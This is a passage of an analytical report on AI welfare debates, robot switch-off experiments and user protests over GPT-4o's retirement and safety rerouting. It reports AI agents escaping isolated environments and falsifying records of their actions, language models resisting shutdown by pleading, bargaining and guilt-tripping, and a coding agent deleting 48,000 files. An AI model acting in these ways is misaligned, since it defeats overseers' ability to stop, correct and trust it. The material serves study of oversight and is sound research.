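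Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, rejects both the premise and the policy. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), published three weeks before Anthropic announced its ban, he argues that AI is not conscious and that consciousness very likely depends on biology. He also calls Anthropic's reasoning circular, because if the company trains Claude on a document that leaves its moral status open, Claude will express uncertainty about it, which is not evidence of an inner life.

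Suleyman worries mainly about control. He expects that a model trained to believe it may deserve protection will act as if it were entitled to freedoms and rights. If such a model became more capable than people, he argues, they might be unable to control it. In an interview reported in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he said that promising a model in training that its welfare would be protected would make the model "extremely difficult to control", and that Microsoft would not do so while he was there. eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’* points out that Microsoft competes with Anthropic, which is a reason to examine his argument closely but not to dismiss it.

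Suleyman illustrates the stakes with an incident in which about 1,200 agents, told to maximise their score on a test, worked together to break out of their isolated environments and falsified records of their actions. He asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed they were unjustly imprisoned. But by his own account, they escaped in pursuit of a high score, so containment can fail without any belief about welfare. The incident does not show how much such a belief would add to the risk. Researchers could study this by training two otherwise identical models, one with the passages on moral status and one without, and comparing how often each evades limits or resists shutdown.

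This argument applies to what Anthropic teaches Claude, but much less to the ban on cruelty, which is a rule for users. A company could forbid pointless abuse and still train its models to deny that they have feelings. The ban also leaves users free to confine an agent, refuse its requests or stop it, since these actions have an obvious purpose. In the same policy update, Anthropic added controls on using Claude to take physical actions autonomously, so concern for a model's welfare did not stop the company from tightening a limit on how the model is used.

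Suleyman also argues that Claude repeats what it has learned about its moral status to developers and users, who then take its words as a sign of an inner self. The Corion experiments partly support this, because people gave AI more moral consideration after reading that one AI was sentient. But the participants were told as fact that Corion had feelings, while Claude expresses uncertainty about its own. Their greater concern also did not consistently reduce their support for bans.

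Users may also see consciousness in a model that has had no such training. TechSpot cites a 2024 University of Waterloo survey of 300 Americans in which 67% attributed some degree of consciousness to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Frequent users were more likely to do so. Changing Anthropic's constitution would not remove that impression.

Suleyman's claims about models could be right even if his claims about users are wrong, and vice versa. An engineer might readily switch off an agent that then resists, or hesitate over one that would have shut down without trouble.

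## Shutting away or switching off a robot that objects

In several experiments, people spent a few minutes with a robot and then either watched somebody shut it away or had to switch it off themselves, while the robot objected. The robots followed scripts, and hidden experimenters controlled them. The participants who read about Corion never had to decide whether to confine it or switch it off.

### Children who watched a robot go into a closet

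In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) introduced 90 children to Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels. The children were 9, 12 or 15 years old, with 30 in each age group. Over 15 minutes, Robovie shook hands with each child, talked about an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug, which 94% of the children gave. A second experimenter interrupted Robovie's turn to guess and told it to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more.

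Robovie objected that this was unfair because it had not had enough chances to guess. The experimenter answered that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie said this hurt its feelings. At the closet door, it said it was scared of being alone in the dark. The experimenter put it in the closet anyway. Another experimenter then interviewed the child for 50 minutes.

| Share of children who said that | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
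|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| It was wrong to stop Robovie's turn | 70% | 93% | 57% | 73% |
| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
| Robovie should receive pay for teaching | 50% | 50% | 24% | 42% |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13% | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| A person cannot sell Robovie | 17% | 12% | 3% | 11% |

Most children thought that Robovie had feelings and deserved a fair turn, but few thought it had a right to be free. They were divided about putting Robovie in the closet, whereas almost all (98%) would have objected to putting a person there and none objected to putting a broom there. A child could therefore want Robovie to finish its turn and still see it as somebody's property. Adults who sympathize with an agent might likewise object to some limits on it and accept others.

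The children's views on Robovie's freedom also depended on who was restricting it. When asked to imagine that aliens had found Robovie on an Earth without people, 63% said the aliens should not sell it, and 72% said they should not keep it in a warehouse for a few years. Perhaps the children accepted human ownership because robots normally belong to somebody, not because they thought a robot had no claim to freedom.

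Every child heard Robovie protest, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the protest from that of 15 minutes of friendly play. The children also only watched the scene. More than half looked towards the first experimenter, but only a handful said anything, and a 9-year-old needs some courage to contradict an adult in a laboratory. The 15-year-olds were less sympathetic than the younger children, and the experiment included no adults for comparison.

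### Does the objection matter more than the friendship?

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, tested the effects of a robot's protest and its friendliness separately. They asked 85 people, nearly all students, to plan a week and play a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. With about half of the participants, Nao joked and talked about its own tastes, while with the others it was polite but kept strictly to the task. After about ten minutes, the experimenter said over a loudspeaker, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot."

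In both groups, Nao stayed silent for some participants and objected for others, saying "Please do not switch me off!" and that it was scared the light would not come back. Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 (30%) left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 (2%) who did not. The difference is 28 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 13 to 42), so the objection almost certainly had an effect, though its size is uncertain.

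The friendly conversation did not make people more likely to spare the robot. According to Electronics360's *Would You Switch Off a Robot That Begs For Its 'Life'?* (2018), 13 people left the robot on after it objected, of whom eight had met the task-focused robot and five the sociable one. The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) reports that 22 people heard the task-focused robot object, which leaves 21 who heard the sociable one. The shares who left it on were therefore 36% and 24%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People liked the sociable robot more, and those who liked it more felt more stress afterwards, but they were no slower to switch it off.

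Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, repeated the test with 106 students in Hungary and varied the participant's role. Some supervised the robot and guided it across a board. Others worked as its equal, and each partner allowed or forbade the other's moves. A third group only talked to it about a route. The experimenter had told everyone to switch the robot off at the end, but when they reached for the button, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

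This time 35 people (33%) left the robot on at the first decision: 13 of the 38 equals, 10 of the 35 supervisors and 12 of the 33 who had only talked. Equals were about six percentage points more likely than supervisors to leave it on, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16 points less likely to 27 points more likely. The experiment is one of the more direct tests of whether working beside a machine as a colleague makes people reluctant to shut it down, but it was too small to give an answer. It also included no one who saw the robot purely as equipment.

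Őrsi and colleagues had no group with a silent robot. But in the earlier experiment, only one of the 42 people left a silent robot on, even though switching it off was optional. The 33% would therefore be hard to explain without the plea.

Some people seem to be unmoved by a robot's objections. In the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, participants with very negative attitudes to robots took about as long to switch Nao off whether or not it objected. In Spatola's *Switch off a Robot, Switch off a Mind?* (2019), as described by Őrsi and colleagues, people who thought of mind and body as separate were more likely to switch off a protesting robot. People's general beliefs about machines may therefore affect their response to a plea more than ten minutes of friendly conversation does.

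### When the instruction is firm

In the first of these switch-off experiments, by contrast, all 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a robot with a cat's face. The researchers had told them beforehand that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. When participants were ordered to switch it off, the robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

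| | Bartneck and colleagues | Horstmann and colleagues | Őrsi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off was | an instruction | an option | an instruction |
| Stated consequence for the robot | loss of memory and personality | none | none |
| Left it on after the plea | 0 of 38 | 13 of 43 | 35 of 106 |

Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* says that every participant turned the robot off because an observing scientist forced them to. According to the original paper, however, the participants were alone with the robot, and nobody pressed them after the first instruction.

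Much of the difference between 0 and 33% may come from how the researchers counted. The 35 people in the Hungarian study include those who told the experimenter that they did not know what to do. The experimenter assured them that switching the robot off was safe and would not harm it. By the researchers' account, participants then turned the robot off whether or not they had needed this reassurance. If so, the plea made some people pause and ask, but a few words from a person in charge could reassure them. Only students who had a free choice left the robot running.

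People can obey such instructions and still feel bad about it. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience studies with a robot as the student. An experimenter told participants to give the robot stronger and stronger electric shocks. Every participant went up to the maximum voltage, although they showed compassion for the robot. An organisation that gives its staff clear orders to shut down a faulty agent could probably count on most of them to obey, whatever they feel about it.

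### What a few seconds of hesitation mean

People who do switch a robot off may take longer if it seems intelligent and agreeable. Bartneck and colleagues varied how good iCat's suggestions were in the game and how agreeable it was. People took an average of 34.5 seconds to switch off the intelligent, agreeable robot and 11.8 seconds to switch off the unintelligent, disagreeable one. They averaged 15 to 18 seconds when the robot had only one of the two qualities. Each average comes from just 8 or 11 people, and the researchers urge great care in interpreting the results. The timing also started with the experimenter's instruction, so it includes any time people spent listening to the robot beg.

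Horstmann and colleagues began timing after the robot's plea and found nearly the reverse. People who switched off the objecting robot took an average of 14.4 seconds if it had been machinelike and 6.2 seconds if it had been sociable. When the robot didn't object, both groups took four to five seconds. The 14.4-second average comes from about 14 people, and the standard deviation was larger than the average, so a few very slow people account for much of it.

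The researchers think that a sudden show of fear from a machinelike robot confused people, and that those who had heard the robot chat about pizza and birthdays were less surprised. If so, a long pause partly reflects puzzlement. It could also reflect curiosity, since people keen on technology hesitated longer when the robot objected than when it stayed silent. Hesitation is therefore a poor measure of sympathy unless researchers also ask people what they were thinking.

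A delay can be harmful whatever its cause. People who had met the machinelike robot took about ten seconds longer to switch it off when it objected. In another ten seconds, the coding agent that deleted 48,000 files would have deleted nearly 4,800 more at the same speed. But a user who can see files disappearing has a reason to hurry, which no participant in these experiments had.

### Pity, uncertainty or nothing to lose

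Horstmann and colleagues asked the 14 people who had left the robot on to explain why, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it because of its fears, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, two wanted to see whether it would go on interacting, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. Although given afterwards, these explanations suggest that pity and respect for the robot's wishes were the main reasons.

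The plea could still have misled some of them. When a robot says it is afraid the light will not come back, it may sound as if it is warning of a fault, and a careful person would stop to ask about that. Several findings from Hungary fit this reading. Participants who felt more tense about the request or less comfortable with the robot were more likely to leave it on. In interviews, a quarter described feeling uncertain, and 6% mentioned inexperience, such as a fear of ruining the robot. The experimenter's reassurance that no harm would follow addressed that worry, but it would also have comforted anyone who pitied the robot.

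Participants may also suspect a trick. *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* reports what people said after an experimenter told them to strike a robot and then excused them from doing it. Thirteen felt tricked, and some had been suspicious beforehand, but many had believed they would have to hit it. One had looked forward to breaking the robot. The children in the closet study were fairly easy to convince. When the interviewer said another child thought someone at a computer was controlling Robovie, 81% disagreed.

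The use of scripts is less of a problem than it may seem, because the question is how people respond to the words, whoever wrote them. But each experiment used essentially one plea, so we cannot tell whether "I disagree with this decision" would have worked as well as a plea about being afraid of the dark, a fear many people remember from childhood.

A more serious weakness is that participants lost nothing by leaving the robot on. It was not damaging anything, they had finished their tasks, and an experimenter was nearby to deal with it. In Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, participants on average rated the sentence about switching off as halfway between a request and a free choice. Someone who does a robot a harmless favour might still stop it at once if it were about to hurt someone. The 30% is therefore closer to measuring politeness when nothing is at stake than to estimating how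 many people would refuse to stop a dangerous machine.

### An agent without a body

A software agent can put the same plea on a screen, and current models sometimes do something similar without a script. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes shutdown avoidance as a systematic finding in leading language models. Its explanation, which doesn't require feelings or self-awareness, is that a model cannot complete its task once switched off. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a test of whether a model resists when it learns that it will be shut down. Resistance in this test includes pleading, bargaining, playing on the user's guilt and getting the user to argue against the decision.

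Both papers examine what models write, not what people do when they read it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) comes closer, with an experiment in which people chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, sent it a farewell message and then rated how its reply made them feel. But leaving a conversation is a much smaller step than shutting a system down. The protests when OpenAI retired a chatbot are also limited evidence, because the protesters were objecting to a company's decision rather than deciding for themselves whether to shut a system down.

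A body probably strengthens the reaction, even when the robot does not speak. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws while an industrial robot arm appeared to follow their work. The experimenter then asked them to switch it off to prevent overheating. When the arm's motors all cut out together and it collapsed, 17 of 20 students described this in negative terms such as "dying". When it folded up slowly first, only 3 of 20 did, and most said that it had gone to sleep or returned to its place. The collapse upset people, but the paper mentions no refusals to press the switch. A coding agent has no body that can collapse, and its window only stops producing text.

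Shutdown is also less final for most software agents. The iCat participants believed they were permanently erasing a personality, whereas a developer who stops a coding agent can usually start another session with the same model within seconds. Deleting an agent that has months of notes about its user would be more like the iCat case. A sandbox is even less like Robovie's closet, because the agent typically starts work inside it, while Robovie was led away in the middle of a game.

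An agent's lack of a body could make other influences stronger. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) found that how researchers framed a robot and how it behaved changed how much of a mind people saw in it in virtual settings but not in real ones. If this holds for agents, a vendor's description might matter more for an agent on a screen than for a machine in the room. But the experiment concerned mind perception, and seeing more of a mind in an agent does not necessarily make people unwilling to stop it.

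The effect of the words themselves seems most likely to carry over to AI agents, since one plea changed what people did and a friendly manner did not. A company can reduce this effect by giving the decision to somebody who has not been working with the agent, or by setting an automatic limit that cuts the agent off after a set amount of time or spending. But an agent's objection may also contain information a good operator would want. If the agent is halfway through moving a customer database, for example, stopping it immediately could leave records in two places. None of the robots gave a reason of this kind. An agent could report unfinished work in a plain status message, which would let the operator weigh the consequences of stopping it without having to consider whether it is afraid.

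## ChatGPT users who opposed changes to GPT-4o

Unlike the people who left a pleading robot switched on, ChatGPT users had no control over whether OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that many of them called a friend. They protested in public, both about the withdrawal and when OpenAI began overriding the model in sensitive conversations. These protests could show whether people who see an AI as a companion oppose limits on it, if we separate objections to the limit from objections to losing a product. GPT-4o mostly answered these users in text, so the limit applied to what it said rather than to actions such as deleting files.

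### Removal, rerouting and retirement

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI removed it and replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 (Yiwen Wu, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

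The second dispute concerned safety. On 26 August, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death, amid claims that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach", according to Ars Technica's *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"*. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer, and in OpenAI's tests they had followed safety guidelines more consistently.

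By late September, GPT-4o users had noticed other models answering their emotional messages. Beebom's *ChatGPT Gets Parental Controls as GPT-4o Users Push Back* reports that adults complained OpenAI was treating them like children. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement reproduced in Willison (2025) that the system switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

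On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business and education customers could keep using it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers also kept some access through the API, which lets other programs use a model.

### Which of these changes was a safety limit?

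Rerouting fits the definition of containment fairly well. An automated system monitors the conversation and stops the chosen model from answering when it detects something like acute distress. The user keeps GPT-4o for everything else. Removing or retiring a model fits less well, because it takes away the whole product, including help with recipes and short stories, and companies retire old software for many reasons.

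OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because most people had moved to GPT-5.2 and it had now made the improvements GPT-4o's users had asked for. But *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima, cites people briefed on the decision who said that OpenAI was scrapping the model partly because the company had found its potential for harm difficult to contain. Doctors had linked GPT-4o to cases of psychotic delusions, and a judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered breakdowns.

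The retirement was therefore partly a safety measure, though the announcement did not present it as one. Users who believed the public explanation could oppose the retirement without meaning to oppose a safety limit. They may still have known about the safety concerns, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in a public Q&A in October that the model was harming some users. The newer models also had more guardrails. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that these guardrails discouraged the kind of social relationship users had formed with GPT-4o, which was part of their complaint about GPT-5.2.

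### What people wrote under the hashtag

Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts on X, covering August 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 57,419 were clear enough on their own to classify. Only 7.9% were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and similar interventions, compared with 15.3% about how OpenAI had responded to its users and 14.9% about people's experiences with GPT-4o.

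About 10% of the classifiable posts, whatever their main theme, called on OpenAI to stop or reverse interventions in the model's behaviour. Even this figure probably overstates opposition to safety limits, because the category also covers demands about other changes to the system that made the model less capable or more rigid.

Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, the most common was trust and the relationship with the model. But people who objected to interventions gave different reasons from those who wanted access to the model. Wu reports how often each reason appeared with each demand, and dividing by the share of posts that gave any reason makes the groups comparable:

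| Reason | All posts with a reason | Posts demanding access to GPT-4o | Posts opposing interventions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trust and relationship | 37% | 40% | 18% |
| Interaction style and response quality | 31% | 28% | 44% |
| Users' rights | 29% | 40% | 22% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% | 27% | 57% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% | 20% | 28% |

Each post could have up to two reasons, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Users who opposed interventions cited the relationship less than half as often as users who demanded access, and mostly complained that the substitute was worse. Only about 700 posts, or 1.2% of the classifiable ones, both opposed interventions and cited trust or the relationship. If affection for GPT-4o were the main reason users opposed interventions, we would expect many more.

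Still, a complaint about quality can come from attachment. Wu's category for interaction style includes empathy, and someone who misses the old model as a friend may say that the new one writes badly. The reasons people gave in their public posts may differ from their motives.

Wu's categories also do not separate concern for the AI from concern for its users. The rights and welfare category, which appeared in 12% of posts that made a demand, covers the moral status of AI, the rights of users and respect for people's relationships with AI. The argument from sympathy requires protesters to have thought that rerouting or retirement wronged GPT-4o, and we cannot tell how many did.

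### How much the posts can tell us

The corpus consists of posts by people who chose to use a hashtag demanding GPT-4o's return. Subscribers who welcomed the rerouting, or never noticed it, had little reason to use the hashtag. The average account posted almost ten times, so a few very active people could strongly affect the percentages.

GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, coded the posts. Wu has so far tested the coding of reasons on 200 posts, comparing a human's labels with the majority label from five AI models. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.80 for the lack of an equivalent but only 0.62 for trust and relationship. Wu has not yet done this test for themes or demands, so the 7.9% and the last two columns of the table are less certain than the size of the corpus suggests.

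OpenAI said in January 2026 that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts this at about 100,000 people, while the Wall Street Journal article says it could be hundreds of thousands. Even if every account in Wu's corpus belonged to a different GPT-4o user, those users would be about 6% of the lower estimate.

The 0.1% figure probably understates how popular the model was among people who could use it. Only subscribers paying at least $20 a month had access, and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. If, hypothetically, 5% of ChatGPT users had access, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access.

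### How many protesters were attached to the model?

Two smaller studies examined attachment more closely, but both used posts collected in August 2025, before OpenAI had announced the rerouting. They provide evidence about how people reacted to losing GPT-4o, but not about what anyone thought of a safety limit.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, written between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read and coded all of them. About 27% expressed relational attachment, for example by calling the model a friend or mourning it. About 13% described dependence on the model for work or other practical tasks, and 6% expressed both, so almost half of the posts about practical dependence also expressed attachment. One user who relied on the model for work also saw it as a partner, and complained that losing "my partner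 in my creative business" without notice was a blow to that business.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) found more attachment in a smaller sample of 150 posts from 8 and 9 August. It appeared in 58 of the 74 Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the 76 English ones (38%). Each post went into a single category, and ambiguous posts went into the more emotional one, which would have raised both figures. Naito attributes the difference to a stronger sense of interdependence in Japanese culture but did not measure this. The two groups may also have differed in age or in how they used ChatGPT.

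Naito did not measure the impact of attachment on "regulatory acceptance", although the paper's subtitle mentions it. Nobody answered a question about regulation, and the categories did not include support for or opposition to a rule. Naito argues that once people are attached to a model, companies and regulators have less time to change its behaviour before resistance makes this too difficult. That may be true, but a count of sad posts after a company withdraws a product cannot show it.

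### Work, payment and notice

People might have protested just as loudly without any attachment to GPT-4o. OpenAI said that some subscribers wanted the model back because they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, though they also preferred GPT-4o's warmth. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, includes a complaint that a novelist could also make about an editing program. The user said that GPT-4o had identified irony and symbolism in fiction without prompting, while GPT-5 falsely claimed to have read a story.

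Others objected to losing a choice they had paid for. In Lai's sample, 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% used the language of rights. Posts about lost choice were not reliably more likely than other posts to use the language of grief or friendship. Lai concludes that the forced change helped turn private grievances into a collective protest about rights.

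Part of this association may come from the definitions, because Lai's measure of rights language included words about choice and consent, which people who complain about a forced change are likely to use anyway. But the explanation also fits the rerouting, where the system overrode a choice the user had made from a menu. Someone who sees ChatGPT purely as software could resent that as much as someone who sees it as a friend.

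Lack of notice explains less of the opposition. Users had no time to prepare in August 2025 and about two weeks before the retirement in February 2026, yet Wu's count of daily posts peaked around the retirement. Two weeks was still short, given that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). People could also stop protesting in August once OpenAI restored the model, which it did not do in February.

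### Did the newer models become colder or more careful?

Many users said that GPT-4o's successors lacked its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by sending the same scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios. An AI judge scored 2,100 replies from 1 to 10, using criteria based on clinical psychology.

| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
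|---|---:|---:|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy could easily be due to chance, but the other two differences could not. In a scenario about a child who self-harmed, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for detecting the crisis when the child first disclosed it, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy.

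If they are right, some of the people who mourned GPT-4o as a friend were objecting to a limit without recognising it, and Wu's 7.9% is too low. But the experiment included no users, so it cannot show what users noticed. Subscribers were comparing GPT-4o with models larger than GPT-5-mini, in conversations that often drew on months of shared history. A model can also acknowledge a user's feelings well and still lack the humour or familiarity that made the user fond of its predecessor.

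### Replika's restrictions in 2023

An earlier protest, by users of Replika, was more clearly about a limit. Replika is a companion app whose users can choose to have a friend, a partner or a spouse. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could see sexual content. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues recount in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) that Replika responded by strengthening its age checks and removing erotic role play for users worldwide. Companions that had flirted with users now replied "let's change the subject".

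Users described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In response to the protest, on 24 March the company let everyone who had joined before February restore their old companion, including the erotic role play. Erotic role play had been part of a paid subscription, so these users had also lost something they had bought.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises research comparing Reddit posts about the change to Replika with posts about the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Both changes provoked a backlash, but Replika's users expressed more sadness and a stronger sense of having lost the companion completely. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to want its former state back. This is some of the more direct evidence that people who see an AI as a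 companion are more likely to oppose changing it, though these people may also have used the chatbot more and therefore lost more.

Disappointment with a product seems to explain only part of users' opposition to the changes. When researchers asked Replika users to imagine losing their companion, the users expected to be not noticeably more disappointed than if they lost a favourite app, brand or car. But they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, and the only thing they expected to mourn more was a pet.

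De Freitas and colleagues propose that users mourn because the companion no longer seems to be the same individual. If so, attachment should make people resist some limits much more than others. Rerouting introduces a different speaker during an intimate conversation, and Replika's filter made an affectionate partner turn cold. A spending cap or a sandbox wouldn't change the companion's personality, so even someone in love with it might not mind. The two protests don't show whether this is true, because both were about changes to how the AI talked.

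### What the protests changed

OpenAI conceded more on the product than on the safety limit. In response to the first protest, it restored GPT-4o for subscribers, and it kept the model in ChatGPT until about six months after first removing it. OpenAI also says that users' feedback shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. In January 2026 it promised to reduce unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses", which would loosen some restrictions, though not necessarily the rerouting.

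OpenAI gave users more notice of later retirements. Its *Model Release Notes* record that in May 2026 it gave 30 days' warning for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3. OpenAI did not say whether the protests were the reason.

After the second protest, Turley explained the rerouting, but OpenAI did not withdraw it. The third protest did not prevent the model's retirement, even though more than 20,000 people had signed petitions. Naito's warning that attachment makes a model hard to change is therefore only partly right. OpenAI delayed removing a popular model, but added a safety limit to it while its most devoted users were watching closely.

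Attachment can also give a company a reason to tighten limits. OpenAI planned to allow mature content in ChatGPT for adults who verified their age, but abandoned this "adult mode" in March 2026. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reasons cited included concerns about emotional over-attachment and companies' power over users' intimate lives.

Lee and colleagues studied people with AI companions through Reddit posts, a survey of 43 people and 13 interviews. Participants found model retirements and new guardrails more disruptive to their relationships than the opinions of friends or the public. Many thought the companion had some will of its own, which the platform's rules either let it express or suppressed. To preserve the relationship, people wrote instructions that restored the companion's old behaviour, or they moved the companion to another company's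 service.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some GPT-4o users built their own versions of the model through the API. This would take their conversations outside ChatGPT, where OpenAI had introduced the rerouting. A count of protest posts will miss this form of resistance, which is open to anyone with the skill, whether they value the model as a friend or as a good editor.
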